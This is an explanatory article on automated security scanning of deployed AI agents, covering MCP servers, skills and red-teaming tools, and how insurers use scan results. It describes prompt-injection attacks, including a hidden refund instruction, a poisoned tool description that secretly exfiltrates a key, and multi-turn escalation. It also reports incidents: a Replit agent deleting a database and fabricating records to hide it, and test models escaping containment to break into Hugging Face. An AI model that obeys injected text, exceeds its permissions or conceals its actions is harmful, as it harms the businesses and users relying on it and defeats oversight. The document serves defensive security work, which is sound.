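# Automated security scanning of deployed AI agents and its use in insurance underwriting

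## AI agents, security scanners and underwriters

Automated security scanning of AI agents uses software to look for weaknesses in agents that companies have deployed. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human supervision. A security scanner inspects the agent or sends it test attacks, then produces a report that lists each suspected weakness as a finding. Companies buy these scans for their security teams. Insurers and the firms that underwrite on their behalf have also begun to use the results to decide whether to cover an agent's mistakes and at what price.

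Much of the writing on this subject comes from people who sell scans, certificates or insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fullest accounts. It has more than thirty authors from insurers, universities and AI companies, but the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. That company publishes a certification standard for agents and would benefit if insurers came to rely on technical tests.

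### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop puts an agent in charge of its customer-service inbox. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the email, looks up the customer's record, checks whether the shop's refund policy applies, sends the money back and writes a reply. This refund agent is the example used from here on.

The agent's language model only produces text. It can act because the software around it detects text in a set format, such as a request to run a refund function with a certain order number and amount. The software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, the model produces the next step, and the loop repeats until the task is done. Each such function is called a tool. The shop can write its own tools or connect the agent to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through a shared standard called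 the Model Context Protocol. The shop's payment company might run one that offers refunds, new charges and a list of past transactions. The agent needs only refunds but may get all three unless somebody restricts the connection, and Trout and colleagues count overly permissive MCP servers among the common security weaknesses of agents. A skill is a package of instructions and code that adds an ability, such as a guide to handling warranty claims with a script that calculates the value of an old kettle. The model follows the guide as it follows the shop's own instructions, so a skill from a careless or hostile author is a risk.

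Prompt injection works because the model receives the shop's standing instructions, the customer's email and the order record as one stream of text, in which nothing reliably separates commands from material to read. Developers can label the email as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, which makes the model less likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee that it won't. An attacker can send a complaint about a kettle and add, in white letters on a white background, a sentence claiming that management has approved refunds on five more orders, payable to a new card. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction, its tools issue the refunds using the shop's own credentials. The attacker never stole a password or broke into a server, which causes trouble when the shop later makes an insurance claim.

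The "rule of two" is the simplest explanation of why some agents are much more dangerous to deploy than others. In Trout and colleagues' version, an agent should have permission to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, read non-public data, and either communicate outside the company or make material changes inside it. An attacker who wants to steal data needs an agent that can do all three, because the agent has to read the attacker's text, access the data and send it out.

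The refund agent has all three. The shop could remove one by having the agent draft refunds and replies for a clerk to approve, or by replacing email with a form where customers pick a reason from a menu. Either change would remove some of the convenience the shop bought the agent for, which is presumably why agents with all three permissions exist. An agent that summarises documents inside a law firm and cannot send or change anything is safer, even if it runs on the same model.

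The rule is coarse, though. An agent that could issue refunds without seeing any customer records would satisfy it and could still give money away. The rule also covers only attacks, but agents can fail without being attacked. Trout and colleagues cite two such failures. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after being ordered to freeze all changes, and made up about 4,000 records to cover the loss.

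### Scans, red teaming, penetration tests and audits

Sellers and buyers use several names for checking an agent, and the differences matter to anyone who has to rely on the result.

A scan is the cheapest check and the easiest to repeat. A scan of the refund agent might flag that the refund tool has no upper limit, or send a few hundred known injection texts and count how many worked. It can indicate that a known kind of weakness is present, but a clean result shows only that this scanner's tests found nothing.

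Red teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or software, to make a system fail. The best red teaming adapts to the system's responses, so a tester whose first email gets a polite refusal sends a second that builds on the reply. Trout and colleagues note that refusals that hold on the first prompt often weaken by the tenth. They also recommend red teaming to find the upper bound of the harm a system could do, but it finds only the worst outcome the testers reached with the time and access they had. A more patient attacker may cause more harm.

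A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break in, followed by a report of what worked. For the shop, it would normally cover the mail server, customer database and staff accounts as well as the agent. It is useful because it can document a working route from outside the shop's systems to its money. Trout and colleagues regard red teaming as analogous to penetration testing, and in some cases identical. A scanner that sends test attacks is already doing a simple form of red teaming, so the label on a report is a poor guide to what the testers did.

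An audit compares a company's systems and practices with a written standard. The auditor asks who at the shop may raise the refund limit, whether anyone tested the agent before launch, and where the incident logs are. This can establish that safeguards exist and that staff follow the procedures, but not that the safeguards would stop an attack, unless the standard also requires tests. Trout and colleagues compare requiring safeguards to asking whether a car has brakes, and requiring tests to asking how far it travels before it stops.

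A false positive is a finding of a weakness that doesn't exist. A scanner's precision is the share of its findings that are real, and its recall is the share of real weaknesses that it reports. If the refund agent has 30 weaknesses and a scanner reports 20 findings, of which 15 are real, the scanner's precision is 75% and its recall is 50%. Anyone can estimate precision by checking each finding. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires knowing which weaknesses the scanner missed, and nobody has a complete list of the weaknesses in an agent in real use. Researchers usually measure recall on test systems where they have planted the weaknesses themselves.

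### What an underwriter decides

An underwriter is the person or firm that decides whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. The terms include the limit (the most the insurer will pay), any sublimits (lower caps on particular kinds of loss), the part of each loss the customer bears, and the exclusions. For the refund agent, an underwriter might offer $1 million of cover with a sublimit of $100,000 for fraudulent refunds, or require a clerk to approve every refund above $200.

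The shop knows more about the agent than the underwriter does, including whether anyone tested it before launch and how many odd refunds turned up last month. If careful shops lose $2,000 a year on average through their refund agents and careless ones lose $10,000, an insurer that cannot tell them apart, and expects equal numbers of each, has to charge everyone a little over $6,000. The careful shops find this too expensive and leave, while the careless ones stay, which economists call adverse selection. The insurer then collects about $6,000 for each $10,000 it pays out, and raising the price does not bring the careful shops back.

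Trout and colleagues point to an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The models were of similar age and ability, but the results differed dramatically, apparently because of their safeguards. Insurers have little information about such differences. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this information gap the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. It says insurers do not know which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the controls they claim to have exist. Questionnaires close the gap only partly, since applicants misunderstand questions and sometimes lie.

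Underwriters may also trust their policyholders too much. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. They compare it with another survey, in which one in five businesses reported having mature governance for autonomous agents. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the surveys asked different questions of different populations, and underwriters may have picked better customers than average.

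Scans appeal to underwriters because they test every applicant the same way and do not rely on applicants' own claims. They are less appealing if applicants can run several scans and submit only the most favorable result.

### Insurance cover in late 2026

Many insurers now cover AI agents' mistakes unintentionally, because their policies do not mention AI and nothing in them excludes AI losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that this "silent cover" made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents as of March 2026. Insurers did not price that exposure, and they and their policyholders may find out what the wording covers only when they dispute a claim. Lyons (2026) notes in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers had the same problem with hacking losses about twenty years ago and responded with exclusions and a separate cyber insurance market.

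The exclusions have arrived quickly this time. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms behind most commercial general liability policies in the United States. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The three forms, as Verisk described them to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, differ in reach:

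| Form | Losses arising out of generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The refund agent fits this definition because its language model writes responses. Trout and colleagues object that the definition groups systems that only return content with agents that act. Even the broadest form would affect few of the shop's likely losses, since general liability insurance mainly covers injuries, property damage and wrongs such as libel. Refunds paid to a thief, or customer records emailed to a stranger, fall under crime, cyber or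 professional liability insurance. The exclusion would hurt the shop if the agent accused an honest customer of fraud in an email that other people saw, and the customer sued.

The number of policies with these exclusions is unclear. Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, with 2,369 in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). These records are insurers' filings with state regulators, which give insurers the option of using a form, so the count does not support the headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). That article does name large insurers that had filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG. CSIS cites a press report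 that state regulators approved more than 80% of such filings, and interprets the filings as insurers securing an option for coming renewals.

Other kinds of policy have acquired wider exclusions. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes "absolute" AI exclusions in directors and officers insurance and in insurance against employment claims. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, showed a Lloyd's Market Association forum an example of an absolute exclusion. One clause excludes claims over promises "actually or allegedly made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent", which describes the Air Canada case almost exactly. Another excludes claims over a company's statements about its own assessment of AI vulnerabilities. Under that wording, a shop sued over an advertisement that it had a clean scan would have no cover.

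Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mostly avoided excluding AI losses, even after several AI companies disclosed security incidents in summer 2026. In July, OpenAI confirmed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Garlick, 2026, *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company*). Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported that insurers such as MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wordings, mostly to clarify how existing cover applies and seldom to exclude anything. In September, Beazley issued a "clarifying endorsement" on AI-related attacks, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement*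 (2026). There had been some narrowing of cover earlier in the year. In April, the broker Assured (2026) discussed a *Financial Times* report that QBE and Beazley were setting sublimits for certain AI losses, including the unauthorized use of a customer's AI systems.

Clarification still leaves a hard case open. Cyber policies generally assume a security event, such as a break-in or an employee's misuse of access. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla AI sells AI insurance, told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that the difficult losses are those with no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorized use of credentials. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. The hijacked refund falls between a break-in and an agent working as designed, because the attacker only sent an email and the shop's own agent made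 the refund with access the shop had given it. Philip James, a lawyer whom Garlick interviewed, expects insurers to cover agents under human oversight more readily than fully autonomous ones.

Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer argued that where AI is a development of an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. Marsh places insurance for corporate clients and has an interest in broad cover, but the argument is a good one. Under the broadest ISO form, a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a claim on the whole job. Insurers reply that AI can repeat one error at scale, which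 is a serious objection. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, which leads to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Doyle also spoke of "very limited claim activity to date", which weakens the case that exclusions are urgent but also leaves insurers with little data for pricing the risk if they cover it.

Affirmative cover, whose wording expressly includes AI losses, is still a small business. It comes as a separate policy or as an endorsement to an existing one, often with a sublimit. The cyber insurer Coalition was early to add an endorsement to its American and Canadian cyber policies (Insurance Business, *Coalition boosts cyber policies with affirmative AI endorsement*), and CSIS reports that the insurer CFC added AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. CSIS puts the highest limits on the market at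 $25 million to $50 million per customer. That is ample for a shop whose AI agent handles refunds, but Trout and colleagues judge it one or two orders of magnitude too low for the largest companies. Buyers also have to read the wording closely. Fenwick warns that an endorsement listing the AI losses it covers can leave a customer with less protection than a policy that doesn't mention AI.

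## Finding agents and inspecting their code and settings

A scanning service can learn a good deal about an agent without attacking it. It must first find the agent and any connected MCP servers and skills. It can then read the code, settings and instructions that determine what the agent can do.

### Searching the internet for exposed systems

Companies such as Censys and Shodan contact addresses across the internet and store the responses. To find MCP servers, researchers search these records for text typical of the protocol and then contact each candidate to check. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) started with 28,715 candidates and sent each one the message that opens every MCP session. 7,973 replied correctly. Two researchers then examined 100 of those by hand, and all but one were MCP servers.

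Researchers can identify these servers reliably, but it is harder to judge the risk an exposed server poses to its owner. An open port shows that some program accepts connections at that address. If the server lists its tools without requiring a login, outsiders can read what the tools are supposed to do, but the tools may not work. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted roughly 90 servers offering tools with names like "run_command" and nine that appeared to process payments. Censys did not run any of these tools, and it warns that many may be dummies or may require a further password. One server that seemed to publish a company's production passwords was probably a decoy.

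Zhou and colleagues found that 41% of the live servers they studied listed tools without requiring a login. Most of a random sample they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The paper doesn't give the sample size, so readers can't tell from it how common such cases are.

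Servers that require a login can also be unsafe. Zhou and colleagues were able to fully test 119 of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, a standard method for letting one service act on a user's account with another. All 119 had at least one flaw in their login process, though this result may not hold for the rest.

Published counts of exposed MCP servers vary widely. The security company Knostic found 1,862 in a 2025 search (Goldberg, *Exposing the Unseen*). Its team checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without a login. In December 2025 the security ratings company Bitsight counted roughly 1,000 without authorization, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Censys counted 12,520 on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 eight days later. Its search had begun only on 24 April, so much of that rise probably came from finding servers that already existed. Censys also notes that its scanner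 could not have listed the tools of a server that properly used the protocol's optional login. Searches of this kind mostly find unprotected servers, which may also explain why all 119 servers Knostic checked were open.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 servers and reported that 91.8% had no OAuth. Some of those servers may still require a login, since 29% of servers in Zhou and colleagues' data used a fixed password or key instead of OAuth. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later, so a list of exposed servers goes out of date quickly.

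Counts of exposed agents have the same problems. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers or rented servers, became popular in January 2026. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 control pages visible from the internet on 31 January, but most still required a secret token to use. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reported over 40,000 instances in the first 24 hours of scanning and flagged 35.4% as vulnerable. SecurityScorecard sells security ratings, so it benefits when exposure looks alarming. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* covered the same research but reported 63% as vulnerable. It gave 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, so counting addresses instead of instances lowers the total by more than a quarter.

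*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, a post on the practitioner's blog CyberDesserts (2026), compares SecurityScorecard's February peak of 135,000 OpenClaw agents with the 63,070 found in a Censys search at the end of March. It attributes the drop to owners tightening their settings, though some of it could come from comparing two different scanners. More usefully, the post points out that when an owner closes the port, the agent disappears from the count but keeps all its permissions.

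A count based on an internet-wide search might miss the refund agent, because it collects email from an inbox and doesn't need to accept connections from strangers. An attacker could still send it a complaint with a hidden instruction.

### Searching inside a company

If a company cooperates, a scanner can search the company's computers directly. Snyk's *Agent Scan* looks in the folders where well-known agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, normally keep their settings, and lists the MCP servers and skills it finds there. This method is fast, but it relies on a list of known agents and folders, so it may miss an agent that the shop's developer wrote from scratch.

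Some MCP servers run on the user's own machine and start only when an agent needs them. The scanner has to start such a server to list its tools, which means running a program that nobody has checked yet. By default, Agent Scan prompts the user for permission each time.

Internal searches also miss agents that run outside the company's own machines. CyberDesserts gives the example of an employee who runs an agent on a personal cloud account with work passwords. Neither a search of office laptops nor a scan of the company's registered internet addresses would find it.

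### How Agent Audit checks code and settings

Once a scanner has found an agent, it can inspect the agent's files. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes an unusually well-documented open-source tool from the University of Southern California. The user points the tool at a folder. One scanner checks Python code, another looks for passwords and keys, and two more check MCP settings and look for excessive system privileges. Together they apply 57 rules.

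Suppose the refund agent has a tool that looks up orders. The model supplies an order number, and the tool pastes it into a database query. An attacker might persuade the model to supply an "order number" that contains database commands, which the database would then run. This is called SQL injection, and Agent Audit looks for it in four steps:

1. It marks the places where untrusted data can enter, such as a tool's inputs, the model's output or a web request. Here that is the order number.
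2. It maps where the data goes as the code copies it from one variable to another.
3. It checks whether the code makes the data safe on the way. The tool could, for instance, send the order number to the database separately from the query, so that the database never treats it as a command.
4. It checks whether the data reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database query, a system command or an instruction to run text as code.

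Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score. A finding inside a function that the agent can call as a tool starts at 0.90, and one in ordinary code starts at 0.55. If the code appears to make the data safe, Agent Audit multiplies the score by 0.20. Findings that score 0.92 or more go into a "block" tier for immediate action, those from 0.60 up to 0.92 are warnings, and those from 0.30 up to 0.60 are informational. Agent Audit hides anything lower as a likely false positive.

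On those figures alone, the order lookup would score 0.90 and produce a warning. A version that handled the order number safely would score 0.18 and be left out of the report. More than 20 other adjustments can also change the score, such as one that lowers it for code used only for testing. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds by experiment, without a formal model, so a score of 0.90 does not mean a 90% chance that the weakness is real. The score also does not measure how much money the shop could lose.

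Agent Audit also checks MCP settings for problems such as access to too many files, servers from unverified sources and missing logins. It can connect to a running MCP server and read the tool descriptions without using the tools. These descriptions matter because the model uses them to decide what to do. For example, Censys found a server, apparently built as a demonstration, with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the agent to first read the user's private login key and secretly pass it along.

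### What Agent Audit's test results are worth

On synthetic test cases, Agent Audit had a precision of 98.51% and a recall of 100%. Zhang and colleagues also built Agent-Vuln-Bench, a set of 22 code samples in which experts had marked 42 weaknesses. Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 and reported six false positives, for a precision of 86.96% and a recall of 95.24%.

The Agent-Vuln-Bench result deserves more weight than results on synthetic cases. Synthetic cases mainly show that the rules do what their developers intended, because people usually write a test case with a particular weakness in mind. Agent-Vuln-Bench includes reconstructions of published vulnerabilities and patterns from agents in real use, which are messier. However, the same team built the tool and the benchmark. With only 42 weaknesses, a recall of 95% is compatible with a true figure from about 84% to 99%, even if the samples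 are typical.

Of the 42 weaknesses, the general-purpose code scanners Bandit and Semgrep found 11 and 10 respectively, with no false positives. The comparison favors Agent Audit because ten of the weaknesses were in MCP settings, which the general tools don't analyze. Still, it shows that an ordinary code scan, which many companies already run, can report no problems in an agent that has serious ones.

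### SkillSecurer and its expert reviewers

Skills are harder to check with fixed rules because much of a skill is ordinary prose. An instruction such as "Send a copy of the order to the archive address" may be sensible or may be a way to steal data, depending on whose address it is. A high download count doesn't show that a skill is safe either. The American research organization MITRE (2026) describes a demonstration in which a skill with a hidden malicious prompt was downloaded more than 4,000 times in an hour.

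SkillSecurer, from the Politecnico di Torino, gives a language model the whole skill and asks it to find weaknesses. The model must quote the passage behind each finding, and the software discards any finding whose quotation isn't in the skill. In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) tested it on 345 skills with planted attacks. They took 165 from the existing Skill-Inject collection and generated the other 180 by planting nine kinds of attack in each of 20 skills. A scanner got credit only if it identified the planted passage, which is stricter than giving credit for any alarm.

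SkillSecurer, using the model Claude Sonnet 5, found the attacks in all 345 test cases. This result is impressive but somewhat flattering, because the team had picked Sonnet for doing best on the same 165 Skill-Inject cases, and the other 180, generated cases were based on 20 skills in which SkillSecurer had previously found nothing wrong. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, it found 97.0% of the Skill-Inject attacks and 91.7% of the generated ones. Every test skill contained an attack, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

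Mecca and colleagues had human reviewers check findings from two scans. The first scan covered 130 skills that another benchmark had labelled normal and produced 87 findings. Three experts judged each finding, and a majority confirmed 74, or 85%. The second scan covered 954 popular skills from the marketplace skills.sh and produced 289 findings in 168 skills. Three reviewers judged 100 of these findings, and a majority confirmed 84.

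The reviewers split two to one on 29 of those 100 findings. Most of the disputed findings depended on assumptions about what an attacker could control. Such frequent disagreement among experts limits how exactly anyone can measure a scanner's precision. The confirmed findings were cases of careless design, with no sign of deliberate attacks. The reviews measure only SkillSecurer's precision on these skills, not its recall.

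### The main tools and their owners

Large technology and security companies own most of the well-known tools. Mecca and colleagues' survey of skill scanners covers every tool below except Agent Audit.

| Tool | Owner or maker | What it inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Scan | Snyk | Installed agents, MCP servers and skills; part of the analysis runs on Snyk's servers |
| Skill Scanner | Cisco | Skills, with rules and an optional language model; open source |
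| SkillSpector | NVIDIA | Skills, with rules and an optional language model; open source |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | Skills, as part of a wider red-teaming platform; open source |
| Agent Trust Hub | Gen Digital | Skills, mainly for malicious or unauthorized behavior |
| Socket | Socket | Skills and the other software they depend on |
| Agent Audit | University of Southern California researchers | Agent code and MCP settings; open source |

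Ownership of these tools is changing quickly. Agent Scan began as Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, and the old package now installs Snyk's, according to *Agent Scan*, a note by the consultancy Rubinlake. In August 2026 the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security and compliance tools, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). Otto (2026), in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, reported on 4 December that the network security company F5 had agreed to buy Zenity, a specialist agent-security firm. If a buyer or an insurer relies on a particular scan, the scan's owner, name and rules may all have changed by the next renewal.

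### How often scanners disagree

Scanners disagree widely about skills. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub. The share of skills that failed ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Of the 27,111 skills examined by all five scanners, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33.

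*After the Party* (2026) found a similar pattern in the registry of skills for OpenClaw, where three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 listings (38%). The word "flagged" also overstates the scanners' results. One scanner, based on a language model, labelled 22,862 listings "suspicious" and only one "malicious".

*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), which studied the same registry, found that disagreements between scanners largely matched differences in what they inspect. A tool that checks files for known malware and a tool that analyzes instructions can reach different results on the same skill and both be right. An underwriter who counted only the findings shared by several scanners would therefore discard some real ones.

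Accuracy figures for a single scanner vary just as much. Three research teams tested Cisco's Skill Scanner in 2026:

| Test | Scanner settings | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) | Rules only, with a threshold for the number of alerts | 91% (73 of 80) | 55% (33 of 60) |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With a small language model | 85% | 67% (40 of 60) |
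| *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) | Fixed settings, on sources held back for testing | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Mecca and colleagues | Rules only | 0.6% to 2.2% of planted attacks | Not tested |
| Mecca and colleagues | With Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% to 94% of planted attacks | Not tested |

Much of the gap between 91% and 2.5% probably comes from how the researchers turned the scanner's output into a verdict. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, the typical harmless skill and the typical malicious skill each produced one alert. Counting any alert as a detection therefore catches nearly all the malicious skills but also flags half the harmless ones, while counting only serious alerts catches almost none. The test skills also differed, and a strong language model made a large difference. A report containing only "scanned with Cisco Skill Scanner, no issues found" omits most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

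Results on a developer's own benchmark can be even more misleading. Mecca and colleagues note that SkillFortify, another skill scanner, scored about 97% on a combined measure of precision and recall when tested on cases its developer generated. On *MaliciousSkillBench*, it caught 25.3% of malicious skills and flagged 49.9% of harmless ones.

### Why scanners flag harmless things

Most of these false alarms come from judging a piece of code or text without knowing its purpose. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), by the developers of a library of skills for researchers, describes a typical case. A skill reads its own access key and sends it to the service that issued it to log in, but three of the scanner's rules treat this as theft of a secret. The refund agent would set off the same alarm whenever it contacted the shop's payment company. The developers have a reason to dismiss findings about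 their own work, but they also acknowledge that a similar-looking alert was genuine and that they fixed the problem.

Snyk's scanner flagged 326 of the 954 popular skills in Mecca and colleagues' study, and 263 of those triggered a rule about exposure to outside content. The warning is accurate, but some agents need outside content to do their work, such as those that answer customers' emails. Without that rule and another about outside software and files, only 61 skills would have been flagged.

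Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether context would resolve such alarms. In 2,887 cases where two scanners had flagged the same skill, they compared the skill with the rest of its project on GitHub. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Two researchers manually reviewed the 18 projects still available from a sample of 20 and judged them all harmless.

The 0.52% figure is a poor estimate of the share of skills that are malicious. The comparison relied on a language model that read only short extracts from each project, and an attacker can write a convincing project around a malicious skill. The sample also left out ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest share of flagged skills, because its skills had no GitHub project to compare. Still, the study makes a strong case that high failure rates on marketplaces reflect how the scanners work more than how safe the skills are.

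The most careful check of MCP servers is in *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro. Their AI agent read the code of about 19,000 open-source MCP servers and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass, meant to remove obvious mistakes, left more than 15,000. They gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent built on a different model, which kept 438. They then checked those 438 by hand and found that 93 were exploitable, which is 21% of the findings that had survived three rounds of AI review and about 4% of the sample.

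More than half of the 438 failed because the AI had ignored the surrounding code. For example, it reported a flaw that would let an attacker change a database through a server that already let its users do so. The share of real weaknesses could be somewhat higher than 4%, because nobody checked the 1,849 findings that the last agent rejected. Oliveira and Fiser's headline estimate of 770 vulnerabilities is less reliable because it multiplies the number of servers by a rate per finding. Multiplying the 15,000 findings by that rate gives about 600.

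### What inspection cannot see

Better tools could close some of the gaps. Agent Audit, for example, does not follow data from one function to another, so it could miss the flaw in the order lookup if the lookup passed the order number to a second function that ran the query. It also checks JavaScript and TypeScript much less thoroughly than Python.

Scanning files leaves other gaps, however good the tool is, because the running system can differ from the files. Padilla notes that a live server may run a different version from the published code, with settings that its operator added later. A skill can also include instructions to fetch a web page and follow the steps on it, which the page's owner can change after the scan.

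The main limit of inspection is that it cannot show how the model will respond. Mecca and colleagues took five skills with reported weaknesses and tried to exploit each one with six different models. The attacks worked in 13 of the 30 combinations. One skill could be exploited with five of the six models, and another with none. Each skill's text was the same for every model, so a scanner that read only the text would have given the same report for all six. Inspection can show the shop that its refund tool has no upper limit and that customers' emails reach the model unfiltered. To learn whether the model would obey an instruction hidden in one of those emails, the shop has to send it test emails.

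## Attacking a running agent automatically

Automated red teaming uses software to write test messages, send them to a running agent and record what the agent does. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report* and *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describe two such scans in the company's Prisma AIRS product. Giskard's *Review scan results* describes a competing service. Both companies sell these scans, so their manuals are more reliable as descriptions of the scans than as evidence of their effectiveness.

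Several open-source tools do similar jobs. NVIDIA's garak mainly sends prewritten attacks and checks the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for security teams that want to build their own attacks, including ones that run over long conversations. Promptfoo generates tests from a description of the application. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company behind Promptfoo.

### A run against the refund agent

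The scanner first has to connect to the agent to send messages and read the replies. For the refund agent, a test mailbox would be enough. The shop should connect the scanner to a copy of the agent with invented customers and a dummy payment system, because a successful attack on the live agent would pay out real money. The copy needs the same model, instructions, tools and limits as the live agent, or the scanner will be testing a different system.

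Next, the scanner builds a profile of the agent's purpose and tools. The shop can supply this information, or the scanner can query the agent for it. If the profile omits the refund tool, the scanner may spend the whole run trying to make the agent write something offensive and never request a refund.

The profile helps the scanner choose its goals. For the refund agent, one goal might be to get a refund on an order that doesn't qualify, and another might be to get a stranger's home address. Palo Alto Networks sorts goals into categories such as goal manipulation, tool misuse and toxic content, and customers can add their own. It also tests for memory poisoning, in which an attacker gives the agent false information that it stores. The scan rates the attack as high severity only if the agent relies on the false information in a later session.

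The attack library scan then sends prewritten attacks. In the other Prisma AIRS scan, an attacking agent writes its own, starting with simple techniques and moving to more sophisticated ones. Some attacks are single-turn, meaning one message and one reply. Others are multi-turn and use published strategies such as Crescendo, which begins with harmless requests and escalates gradually. Against the refund agent, a multi-turn attack might open with an ordinary question about the returns policy and ask for an exception several emails later.

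The scanner records each exchange. Giskard shows customers the exact prompts, the agent's responses, whether each attack succeeded, and why the result counts as a vulnerability. For an agent with tools, the record should also include every tool call and its inputs, such as the order number and amount for a refund.

A judge, usually a language model or a set of rules, decides whether each attempt succeeded. Palo Alto Networks judges a multi-turn attack only after the conversation ends. The scanner then divides successes by attempts to get the attack success rate. If 12 of 200 attempts on the refund agent succeed, the rate is 6%. Most products also turn the results into a score or a grade.

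### Harmful replies and harmful actions

A "successful" attack on the refund agent could mean several things. The agent might promise a refund in an email without issuing one. It might call the refund tool, but the payment system rejects the request because the amount is over a limit. Or the payment might go through. Only the payment loses money immediately, but a promise can also cost the company money, as it did for Air Canada. A test with a dummy payment system can show that the agent would call the tool, but whether the shop would then lose money depends on the limits in the real payment system.

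A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of harmful requests, in plain chat and with tools. They used fixed rules to check the tool calls for 20 kinds of forbidden action. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to a forbidden call when the model had tools.

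The 10% figure makes Command R 7B look safer than it was, because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The versions of the requests with tools also named the tools to use, and this difference in wording may explain some of the gap. Adding safety reminders to the models' instructions cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B. None of the five was a leading commercial model, but *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) notes that other researchers had already found the same gap in frontier models.

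An agent can also do harm while its reply looks normal, so a scanner that judges only replies can miss an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that sells red teaming. Participants usually had to make an agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a planted email made the agent mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model checked whether the final reply revealed the attack.

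The 464 participants succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause.

### What the success rate counts

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but there are several ways to count both. In Gray Swan's competition, participants held 271,588 conversations with the models, submitted 67,634 attacks for judging and succeeded with 8,648. That is a success rate of 3.2% per conversation or 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues use the lower figure.

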